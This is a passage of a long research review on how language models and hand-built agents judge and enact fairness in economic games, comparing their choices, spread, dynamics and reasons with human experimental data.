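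The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They thought it about as appropriate for a model to refuse on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse, so they didn't mind models enforcing fairness. They also thought it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer if a model had made it than if a person had. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people consider it unfair for a model to give away too much of its user's money. However, refusing an offer of 8 out of 10 doesn't protect the user, because it also takes away the 2 they would have kept.

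These are judgements about imagined cases. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied what people do when their own money is at stake. Their 2,905 participants played games in which a January 2023 version of ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the earnings.

When dividing 10 units with another person in the ultimatum game, proposers offered 4.81 on average if that person would respond and 4.53 if ChatGPT would respond for them. Proposers may have expected ChatGPT to accept less, which it did. That expectation can't explain a similar gap in another game, in which the other player could send 2 units, the experimenter tripled them, and the participant decided how many of the 6 to return. Participants returned 2.55 if the person had decided to send the units and 2.35 if ChatGPT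 had. Returning less couldn't change the decision to send, which had already been made, so participants were somewhat less generous to a person because a machine had acted for that person.

Responders set nearly the same minimum for offers from a person (4.12) as for offers from ChatGPT (4.17). Participants reacted when they knew that a machine had decided, but they behaved no worse when they didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often.

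### The argument that context defeats algorithms

Findings like these suggest a general argument against programming fairness:

1. What people consider fair depends on features of the situation other than the payoffs.
2. Nobody has a map from those features to the norms that apply.
3. An agent responds only to features that its designer wrote into it or that varied in its training.
4. An agent will therefore get some cases wrong even though people agree about them.

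Bicchieri points out that an economist can explain almost any result by saying that preferences depend on context, but can't predict anything without a mapping from contexts to preferences. "No such mapping has ever been provided," she wrote in 2005.

Some arithmetic shows how large such a map could be. Suppose every feature is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the proposer earned the money. With *n* features there are $2^n$ possible situations, and a rule has to say whether a given division is fair in each of them. The number of possible rules is therefore

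$$2^{2^n}$$

An observer who considers only whether the donor helped and whether the recipient was good can face 4 situations, so there are 16 possible assessment rules. Three such yes-or-no features give 8 situations and 256 rules. Ten give 1,024 situations and $2^{1024}$ rules, a number with 309 digits.

Learning a rule takes far fewer verdicts than there are possible rules, because each verdict rules out half of the rules that remain. With ten features, 1,024 verdicts are enough to identify any rule. Thirty features would require more than a billion verdicts, but only if a verdict in one situation reveals nothing about any other. Real norms are probably much simpler than an arbitrary rule. If only two of the ten features matter, there are 45 possible pairs and at most 16 rules for each pair, or 720 rules in all. About ten verdicts carry enough information to identify one of them.

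People must rely on some simplification like this, since nobody is told what is fair for every combination of features. Few of Niszczota and Antoniou's participants had probably seen much of language models dividing money, but they extended the norm of an even split to this new case. The experiment doesn't show how they did this, but it suggests that people can apply a norm without knowing what is fair in every case. An agent without that knowledge may therefore be able to do the same.

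An agent might also avoid the map by relying on people's expectations. In Bicchieri's formula, context matters only through *N*, the amount that the norm requires. An agent that knows *N* is 4 dollars doesn't need to know whether the reason is merit, a market or local custom. Niszczota and Antoniou report that Krupka and Weber found people's willingness to comply with norms stays stable while the norms change with the situation. This is consistent with the idea that expectations summarise context.

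Designers can measure these expectations with surveys, but each survey covers only the situation it describes. In a new situation, the agent has to predict how people would answer. According to Bicchieri's theory, people sort situations into familiar types, such as a gift, a contest or a sale, each with its own "script" of expected behaviour. They depart from equal division when they have an accepted excuse or when the situation fits a different script. This gives the agent a starting point, but the theory doesn't specify how to recognise the right script or how far from equality to go.

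Agents with fixed strategies clearly respond only to what their designers coded. Chhabra, Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2024), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, built an agent that counts part of the other player's payoff as its own. This did not make the agent fair, because it still did best by taking everything if it valued the other player's money even slightly less than its own. As a responder, it accepted any offer. Chhabra and colleagues therefore added a threshold below which the agent treats a share as unfair. The threshold is fixed in one version, and in another it depends on the agent's social closeness to the other player. The second version can treat a friend differently from a stranger, but it can't treat earned money differently from found money unless someone adds another variable.

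The claim is also true of language models, but it limits them much less. Their training text describes contests, sales, gifts, family quarrels and many arguments about who deserves what. These situations differ in far more ways than a designer could list, and the models may have learned much about how context affects fairness from them. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (2024), an early study, found that the model's advice about giving took account of reciprocity but not of strategic risk, so it seemed to have picked up one relevant feature and missed another. *Learning to Be Fair* (2026) uses language-model agents with different roles and moral commitments, which negotiate over what is fair instead of following a standard the designer set in advance.

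The conclusion also applies only where people agree. If most people think a dictator ought to share evenly but one in five thinks the dictator ought to keep everything, an agent that does either will act fairly in some people's view and unfairly in others'. The argument is therefore strong against fixed strategies in situations their designers didn't foresee. Its strength against language models depends on whether they respond to the relevant features and ignore the rest.

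### Group labels and shared history

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this for one kind of context, group membership. People favour their own group even when an experimenter assigns the groups arbitrarily, and earlier studies reported that language models do the same. Chen asked whether the models respond to the group's name or to what its members do. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including several released in 2026.

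In the main experiments, Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent had a log of what it had given and received. Chen then gave each agent pairs of separate decisions that differed in only one respect, such as whether the agent could see the group labels. Favouritism is the points given to the agent's own group member minus the points given to the other recipient, so it can range from −10 to 10.

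The agent had to give away all ten points in the "costless" version of these decisions, but could keep as many as it liked in the "stake" version. Without any history, the group label alone led GPT-4.1 mini to show 6.2 points of favouritism in the costless version, but only 1.8 in the stake version. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect, median favouritism fell from about 6 points to about 2.

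History, by contrast, had a larger effect in the stake version. Seeing the log of the ten rounds increased GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism by 0.4 points in the costless version and 3.8 in the stake version. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the increase in the stake version was between about 3.5 and 8 points. Most models also favoured strangers who had their group's label but had never taken part, and this effect generally grew with the number of rounds.

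History had a small effect in the costless version partly because the scale has an upper limit. When the label alone already led the agent to give nearly all the points to its own group, history could raise that share only slightly.

A language model has no use for points, so its "stake" exists only in the task description. Deleting the words "you receive nothing either way" from the prompt with no stake reduced the share of ten-to-nothing divisions from more than half to a quarter, and adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. People don't seem to go to such extremes when nothing real is at stake. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) found that people's choices clustered more around an even split when the money was hypothetical, though those people were dividing it between themselves and one other person.

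Chen's measure of favouritism also mixes bias with generosity. Suppose an agent always gives its own group three quarters of the points it gives away. Its favouritism is 2 if it gives away 4 points, split 3 to 1, and 4 if it gives away 8, split 6 to 2, although it is equally biased in both cases. Agents with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of the ten points, while those with a history usually kept less than 3, so some of the effect of history may come from agents giving more in total.

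### Scripted norms

A change in total giving can't explain why agents would start favouring the other group. Chen tested whether they would by replacing the ten rounds with invented logs. In one log each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, but the insider the agent now had to consider had always been stingy to it, and the outsider had always been generous to it. The table shows Chen's results for five of the models in the stake version, with group labels hidden.

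| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed loyalty to their group and conform to what they have seen it do. This result also makes it unlikely that they are just repeating psychology experiments from their training text, since people in those experiments favour their own group.

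Testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only with copies of themselves could mislead a designer into expecting them to stay fair in any company. After live play, both models split points evenly almost every time, whether or not they could see the labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. But they had split evenly from the first round, so an even split was the only norm they had seen. When the script showed groups favouring themselves, both models followed it. GPT-6 Astra mostly copied the other agents. Its favouritism was 5.0 when the log contained only other agents' choices and 0.2 when the log contained only its own past choices.

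Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly after live play. It barely followed the script of self-favouring groups, but was much more willing to copy its group's generosity towards outsiders. Chen calls this conformity "asymmetric" and suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on more than what it sees others do.

The scripts showed agents what others had done but not what anyone approved of, so they supplied only what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations, or beliefs about what others do. An agent that learns a norm this way will learn an unfair practice as readily as a fair one. People have some of the same tendency. In Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game experiment, dictators followed what others had done when it conflicted with what others thought was right.

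### One person's record and the group's

Models differ in whether they give more weight to group membership or to an individual's record. When the insider had been stingy and the outsider generous, the four smallest OpenAI models still favoured the insider, while the other 11 favoured the outsider. Showing the group labels increased some mid-sized models' favouritism towards the insider, from −1.6 to 0.5 for GPT-4.1 and from −1.3 to 1.4 for GPT-4o.

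Chen also gave familiar candidates new names so that agents couldn't connect them with the log. With labels hidden, this reduced favouritism to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Favouritism had persisted without labels because the agents recognised individuals. Earlier researchers had taken such persistence as a sign of a lasting group bias.

One member's misconduct hardly affected how agents treated the rest of the group. When a member cheated, 14 of the 15 models gave that member no points, while favouritism towards uninvolved members usually changed by less than 1 point. Chen had expected agents to become more generous to a prize-winner's whole group when the winner shared the prize, but they didn't. Chen's explanation is that one act changes a person's reputation, whereas agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour.

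A public judgement by the group had a stronger effect. In another experiment, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the other members went along. In different versions, the culprits then apologised, they returned the points, the rest of the group reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 if nothing had happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the return of the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. The agent could learn from the reprimand what the group disapproved of, so the reprimand may have worked because it restored a normative expectation as well as an empirical one. Agents running on the stronger models still gave the culprits almost nothing.

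The models also responded to need and merit. When choosing between two strangers, 11 of the 15 models gave between 1.1 and 2.1 more points to the poorer one. Once the models had a history with the groups, wealth made almost no difference in most models. Some models gave less to a member who had won a tournament, because the winner needed it less. GPT-4.1 cut its gift from 6.9 points to 3.9. Whether the winner had played fairly mattered more. In seven of the eight models that Chen tested on this, a winner who had cheated received between 4.8 and 6.4 fewer points than one who had won honestly. Nobody had written variables for need or merit into these agents, so they must have learned from training that such facts matter.

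### The effect of wording

Chen worded the instructions in four ways: the original, plain prose, a compressed list of labels and values, and a version that said "team" instead of "group". The label effect was most sensitive to wording in the costless version of the task, where it shifted by 3 to 5 points. The word "team" alone raised GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum of 10.

In the stake version, the effect of the label was small under every wording, but the effect of history did not always persist. With the plain-prose wording, the history effect fell from 3.8 points to about zero for GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 for GPT-4o. It varied by 2 points or less across the four wordings in only seven of the 15 OpenAI models. The nine stronger models showed an effect of more than 2 points under all four.

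The experiment with buyers and sellers showed that people respond to wording too, but there the words suggested a different kind of situation. "Team" may do the same, because it suggests loyalty. Switching to plain prose doesn't change who gave what to whom, so it shouldn't change what an agent considers fair. According to the argument that context defeats algorithms, agents will miss features they were never prepared for. GPT-4.1 mini, however, had the relevant history both times, and whether it used that history depended on the format of the instructions.

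## What it means for a model to behave like people

GPT-4.1 mini made use of its history with other agents when Chen's instructions came in one format and hardly used it in another. A researcher who had tried only one format could easily have misjudged how the model treats its partners. Comparisons between models and people carry the same risk, because a model can match people in one respect and miss them in another. At least five respects matter:

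- **The average.** Do the model and people make the same choice on average?
- **The spread.** Do the model's choices vary as people's do from one person to the next?
- **The path.** Do choices change over repeated rounds as people's do?
- **The response to a changed situation.** When a change in the game makes people act differently, does the model change in the same direction?
- **The reason.** Does the model make the choice for the reason that people do?

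A model that behaves like people in one sense may not do so in others. For example, McKee and colleagues' agents moved in the same direction as people when they became identifiable, but their average scores were far lower.

### Matching the average and missing the spread

Suppose ten people can each contribute up to 20 tokens to a public good. Three give nothing, four give 10 and three give all 20, so the average is 10. A model that always gives 10 matches the average but reproduces neither the free riders nor the people who give everything. Researchers often measure this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's choices would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. Here, three in ten choices would have to fall by 10 tokens and three in ten rise by 10, so the distance is 6 tokens.

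A second model picks 0, 10 or 20 at random, each as often as people do, so its distance from the human choices is zero. Yet it is worse at predicting what a particular person will give than a model that always guesses 10. Its guesses are wrong by 8.4 tokens on average, compared with 6 for always guessing 10. A researcher who scores predictions one person at a time will therefore prefer the model that always guesses 10, even though its choices never vary.

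Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues used another kind of score in a large 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people. They drew one answer from a model and one from a person, and asked which was more common among people. In the example, the model that always gives 10 beats the 60 per cent of people who gave 0 or 20, and never loses. A randomly chosen person compared with another wins only 24 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score as more human than people do by avoiding unusual answers.

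*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports that the human data came from 88,595 people who had played on MobLab, a platform for economic games. Mei and colleagues reported that the chatbots were on average statistically indistinguishable from a random human, though they gave more weight to the other player's payoff.

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (November 2026) repeated five of these games with newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. They asked each model 50 times for its choice in each of seven roles. Several models scored higher than people on Mei's test, but their answers were so concentrated that a program choosing each tenth of the range equally often would have come closer to the human spread than any of them. By Saxena and colleagues' figures,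 the program would have been closer than GPT-6 Sol by more than 16 per cent of the range.

The narrowness is less surprising than it sounds, because in these games Saxena and colleagues asked one model the same question 50 times without telling it to play different people. They also tested "decision models", a newer kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The leading ones came closer to the human spread than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. But the best of them beat the program that chooses evenly by only 2.4 per cent of the range, so much of their advantage may come just from spreading their answers out.

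An easy way to get more variety from a language model is to raise its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models in 360 combinations of temperature, size and other settings. Higher temperatures widened the choices around a single typical answer, whereas people fall into different types. Someone who never contributes affects a group differently from an agent that contributes nothing in three rounds out of ten. Mixing models of different sizes and settings worked better, raising the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

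### Four hand-built models and 5,950 decisions

The designer of a hand-built model can write differences between agents into it from the start. *The value of values and norms in social simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) tested four such models against 5,950 human decisions from five studies of the ultimatum game. A typical study had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who changed partners every round but kept their roles.

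The four models were:

1. **Learners that care only about money.** Each agent picks a share to demand, or a limit on what it will let the proposer keep. It picks more often the shares that have earned it more.
2. **Value agents.** Each agent weighs its own wealth against fairness. The weights differ between agents and never change.
3. **Norm agents.** Each agent does what it thinks the other side expects. A responder refuses if the proposer keeps more than the average amount it has seen proposers try to keep. A proposer tries to keep an amount halfway between the lowest that responders have refused and the highest they have accepted.
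4. **A mixture** of value agents and norm agents.

Mercuur and colleagues first let the agents play until their behaviour settled, and compared it with how people played in their first round. They counted a model as successful if its averages fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals for people. These intervals were 42.4 to 45.3 per cent of the sum for offers and 76 to 85 per cent for acceptance.

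| | Average offer | Standard deviation of offers | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43.8% | 12.9 | 81% |
| Money-only learners | 44.9% | 25.9 | 60% |
| Value agents | 43.9% | 10.4 | 82% |
| Norm agents | 50.6% | 17.8 | 50% |

The value agents matched people's average offer and average acceptance rate. The money-only learners made realistic offers, but only because their responders refused far too many. The norm agents in the table matched neither average. With other starting conditions they could match the offers, but never both averages at once. The mixture matched both as long as it contained few norm agents.

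The value agents' success is less impressive than it looks in the table. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of two parameters, the average and the spread of the agents' weights, and kept the one that came closest to two human averages. A model with two adjustable parameters can often match two averages. The standard deviation is better evidence because it came out fairly close even though they did not tune the parameters to match it.

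Only the later rounds can show whether norms matter, because the value agents matched the first round without any norms. Over ten rounds, people's offers fell slightly, while their acceptance rate dipped and then recovered. The value agents don't learn, so they can't reproduce either change. The norm agents, which started from people's first-round behaviour, followed the offers closely but failed badly as responders. After one round, each norm responder's limit was the single amount it had seen a proposer try to keep. About half of the later proposers tried to keep more than that, so acceptance fell to about 50 per cent.

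A mixture with around 10 norm agents among the 32 players did best, with most of its averages inside the human intervals. But no mixture matched the human data in every round, and none reproduced the recovery in acceptance after round five.

### Starting like people and going on differently

Language models have more trouble matching how people's behaviour changes over repeated rounds. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models through SILICA, a set of tests covering a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a group of bargaining games, a number-choosing game and a naming game. In the public goods game, the human benchmarks were contributions of 50 per cent of the endowment in the first round and 15 per cent in the tenth, and a model counted as equivalent if it was reliably within 10 percentage points.

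Eight models passed in the first round, but none of them passed in the last. Of the eleven models with enough data, seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. Gemma 2 9B's contributions rose from 50 to 99 per cent. The model that declined, Qwen3-32B, began at 15 per cent and ended at zero, so it missed both benchmarks.

A hand-written rule for conditional cooperation did much better, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent in the same game. The language models also reacted differently from people to punishment. Contributions rise when people can pay to fine each other, but in SILICA, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. They tended to fall furthest in the models that spent most on fines.

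Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5 help narrow down what goes wrong. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the data Teo used, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size. Yet when Teo simply told the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, what the others had contributed on average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

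Teo concludes that the model has a realistic response but doesn't update its expectations from round to round. The slope leaves room for another explanation. Suppose everyone gives a fixed amount *a* plus 0.6 tokens for each token they expect from others. If expectations follow what players have just seen, contributions settle at

$$x = a + 0.6x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{a}{0.4}$$

A group that starts at 10 tokens falls to 2.5 if the fixed amount *a* is 1, but rises to 15 if *a* is 6. A human-like slope therefore produces a human-like decline only if *a* is also low.

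These failures may not occur in larger models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 frontier models from seven developers on 38 games. According to Teo, those models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, whereas the Qwen models generally did not, even when told it was the last round. Cooperation also differed 48-fold between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's models, so a result for one developer's model is weak evidence about another's.

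### Changing the game and changing the page

A model's average behaviour can be close to people's even when the model responds to its situation in the opposite way. In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people playing 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave the same game to five small open models. One of them, Microsoft's Phi Mini, cooperated 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones. Averaged over both conditions, it cooperated 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for people.

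The other four models also failed to reproduce the drop in cooperation that people showed when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated, Falcon and Gemma nearly always did, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners. The comparison with people is imperfect because, when partners changed, Gao and Raffo paired the models with an opponent that had no memory, and people faced no such opponent.

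A model's behavior should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Bin Tareaf tested this by presenting the same rules in different ways. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, with the same wording and payoffs, lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Such large effects were exceptions. When only the presentation changed, the effect was significant in 8 of 71 comparisons. When the change was to what the agents were told, such as giving them a selfish personality, it was significant in 56 of 111. Still, the order a researcher happened to use would have determined whether they called Qwen3-14B highly cooperative or mostly uncooperative.

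SILICA's most informative test uses the ultimatum game. Researchers usually report that people reject offers below about a third of the sum. A model might do the same because it responds to the payoffs or because it reproduces published results from its training data. To tell these apart, Bin Tareaf changed the game so that a responder who refused an offer got 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder that maximises its points would then refuse any offer below 40, while one that reproduces the usual human result would still accept 33 or 37.

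Each model normally played both roles, and most models never offered themselves an amount in the range that would tell the two apart. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each. The models reacted in very different ways:

- R1-Distill, the only model trained for reasoning, refused offers from 10 to 37 more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted 40 and above.
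- Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the published human result and loses money.
- Qwen3-14B moved part of the way, raising its threshold from 25 to 33.
- Qwen2.5-14B moved the wrong way, from 33 down to 10.
- Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when a refusal would have brought 40.

An overall refusal rate would hide these differences, because a model that refuses at random half the time can have the same rate as one that refuses exactly the offers below a threshold.

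R1-Distill's result shows that it responds to the payoffs, but people might respond differently. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that some people would refuse even 45. A responder with an alpha of 1 and no guilt would value that offer at 45 − 10 = 35, because it leaves them 10 points behind the proposer, and would refuse it to get 40. SILICA includes no human data for the changed game, so it leaves open whether people would respond as R1-Distill did.

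### When is a share fair enough?

Economic games with money leave out a difficulty of many real divisions, which is that some things can't be cut in half. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared how people and language models judge shares of indivisible items. They used divisions that met different formal standards, of which three are central:

- A division is **envy-free** if nobody values another person's share above their own.
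- It is **proportional** if each of the *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own valuation.
- It meets the **maximin share** if each person gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into *n* bundles and taking the worst one.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol divide four items that Ann values at $6, $5, $2 and $2. The total is $15, so her proportional share is $5. Her maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself if she had to make three bundles and take the worst. It is $4, because her best split is {6}, {5} and {2, 2}. Suppose each person gets one of these bundles. If Ann gets the $6 item, she envies nobody. If she gets the $5 item, she has her proportional share but envies whoever has the $6 item. If she gets the two $2 items, she has only her maximin share.

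The human judgements came from an earlier study in which 150 people each answered ten questions about dividing ten pieces of treasure among four pirates. Han and colleagues gave each model the same questions in the same order. Some questions were about whether the share was acceptable, and others were about whether the participant would rather keep it or swap with another pirate.

DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer as the matching person 55 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the models, and Phi-4 14B had the highest rate, at 67 per cent. Guessing yes or no at random would give about 50 per cent on the questions about acceptability. Perfect agreement isn't possible, since people shown the same share often disagreed. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with each other. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, reached 61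 per cent, so newer and stronger models weren't closer to people.

Most models set a stricter standard. People accepted shares that met only one of the weaker standards about half the time, most models did so much less often, and the advanced reasoning models almost never did. The gap depended heavily on the question:

| | Share judged acceptable | Share kept when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
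| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |

People seem to treat "acceptable" as a much lower standard than "the best I could get". For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two standards were nearly the same. A researcher who had asked only about swaps would have found these models fairly close to people.

When a swap would benefit both sides, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80 per cent of the time. A substantial share of people sometimes gave up value to benefit another pirate, but most models never did.

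### Training on human choices

Training models on what people chose is the obvious remedy, but Han and colleagues had little success when they tried it with two models. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptability, but mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent on the swap questions. Han and colleagues blame the small dataset, which covered only 372 different questions.

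Larger and more varied data have given better results. In *Divergent Minds*, Teo reports that Akaash Kolluri and colleagues trained models on responses from past social-science experiments. Training brought the models 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers, and the trained models did 15 per cent better than GPT-4o.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 20 models on 12 tasks. The tasks included predicting a person's next move from their earlier ones, and predicting their move in one game from their moves in others. The game records came from 6,279 MobLab players.

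Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out overall. General-purpose models like these predicted the human average more accurately but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained specifically on behaviour preserved that variety but often did worse at predicting individuals. The ten-person example has the same trade-off, since always guessing 10 gives the smaller error for each person but misrepresents the group. Huang and colleagues found that training on diverse behavioural data could improve both scores at once. This is possible because a person's earlier choices help to show which type they are, and a model can use that information instead of guessing the middle or guessing at random.

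### The same choice for different reasons

A responder who accepts 10 tokens out of 100 may want the 10 tokens, may be glad that the proposer gets 90, or may accept every offer without thinking about it. The choice is the same in each case, so data on that choice alone cannot reveal the reason. Similarly, different models can fit the same behavior. Fehr and Schmidt's formula and Bicchieri's make identical predictions for low offers in a plain ultimatum game, and Mercuur and colleagues' value agents fitted the first round as well as their mixture did.

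The usual way to choose between the explanations is to find a change for which they make different predictions. Bin Tareaf had to do this to correct a conclusion about the naming game, in which 24 agents try to settle on one of ten names. Six models reached agreement as fast as the test could detect, and in the five with full records, all of the first twenty pairs matched. This looked like evidence that the models were recalling a convention without negotiating.

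But all the agents had seen the names in the same order, so they might have picked the first one. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, the five models still agreed on a single name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. They shared a preference for certain names, but they also had to negotiate somewhat, which the common order had hidden.

Researchers can also look inside a language model in ways they can't with a person. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B playing the responder in an ultimatum game. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often label, such as altruism. They then strengthened a feature and checked whether the model's choices changed.

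Across four tasks, this technique and a related one usually controlled the model better than telling it to adopt a personality, though more elaborate prompts narrowed the gap. Fan and colleagues show that such a feature can change the model's choice, but showing that it normally does would also require switching it off and checking whether the usual behaviour disappears.

Asking a model for its reasons is easier but less reliable. Han and colleagues had another language model label the reasoning that three models wrote before they answered. This reasoning was mostly about the models' own gain when the question was about a swap, and mostly about whether a share was proportional or envy-free when the question was whether the share was acceptable. A designer's phrasing of the decision can therefore determine which standard of fairness the models apply, to the extent that the written reasoning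 reflects how they decide.

In *Divergent Minds*, Teo proposes a general reason why language models and people differ. People can't fully work out the best strategy, so they take shortcuts that lead them away from it in systematic ways. A language model has been trained on the textbook solutions to famous games and retrieves them, so it should not deviate in these ways.

The evidence in the same paper fits poorly with the idea that models retrieve textbook solutions. The textbook solution to the dictator game is to keep everything, yet the studies Teo surveys found that language models share more than people do. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people, even though the textbook solution is never to cooperate. If the models are retrieving something, it can't be only the textbook solution. They may have learned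 just as much from text about how people ought to behave.

### Famous experiments and the people who took part

Every experiment used as a human benchmark here was probably in the models' training text, so a model that offers 40 per cent in an ultimatum game may be repeating the best-known result in the field. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison has this problem.

Exposure to published experiments during training weakens the evidence from a model's matches with human behaviour much more than the evidence from its failures to match. The decline of contributions in public goods games is well known, yet almost every model in SILICA failed to reproduce it. Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. A model can apparently learn a result in training without reproducing it. Saxena and colleagues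 also cite research in which language models accurately predicted the effects of experimental treatments, even for studies published after the models' training ended. Such studies provide the clearest test because their results can't have been in the training data.

Hand-built models have a similar problem because their designers also know the results, which is why Fehr and Schmidt had to test their alphas on games other than the one they had used to fit them.

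The benchmarks also reflect the particular groups of people studied. Bin Tareaf notes that most of the participants behind SILICA's benchmarks were from universities in Europe, North America and Israel, and that three of its seven benchmarks rest on a single experiment. Its ultimatum test requires an average offer within 5 percentage points of 40 per cent. The Peruvian participants in Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis offered 26 per cent and would have failed, so a model that fails may still resemble some group of people. Huang and colleagues' source includes players from more than 50 countries. The people in Han and colleagues' study were mostly from the United States and Canada.

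Results also depend on which models researchers choose. SILICA and the experiments by Gao and Raffo and by Teo all used fairly small models. Tests on frontier models mostly cover single choices or predictions about people. They give clear evidence that frontier models vary too little, but much less evidence about whether the behavior of groups of them would change over many rounds as it does in groups of people.

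### When matching people is the wrong aim

How closely a model should match people depends on what it is for. A social scientist who wants to forecast how a group will react to a new rule needs a model that shows how responses vary between people and change over time. An agent that bargains with people needs to predict which offers they will refuse, as de Jong and Tuyls proposed, but its own goals don't need to include envy. If an agent acts for one person, that person's wishes matter more than the average person's.

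What people do can also differ from what they approve of. More than a third of dictators give nothing, yet Niszczota and Antoniou's participants rated giving nothing at about −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an even split at about 0.78. A language model that copied dictators accurately would often do something most people consider wrong. A model that copied people would also pick up habits that few designers would want, such as favouring one's own group or turning down guests because of their names.

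A stricter standard than people's is not necessarily better. In the example of the four items, suppose Bob and Carol value them the same way Ann does. An envy-free division would then have to give each person 5 dollars' worth, which is impossible because one item is worth 6. Three agents that insisted on one would never agree, while three people might well settle for 6, 5 and 4. Han and colleagues make this point about negotiation and medical triage, where the people an agent represents bear the consequences of its refusals.

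People also disagree about what is fair, as the students in Bicchieri's survey did about the dictator game, and one agent can't hold several views at once. Han and colleagues recommend that researchers report a model's agreement with people separately for cases where people agree with each other and cases where they don't, since a good overall score can come entirely from the easy ones. They also warn that if many systems adopt the same rule, they would all turn down the same offers, whereas someone else might still accept an offer that one person turns down.
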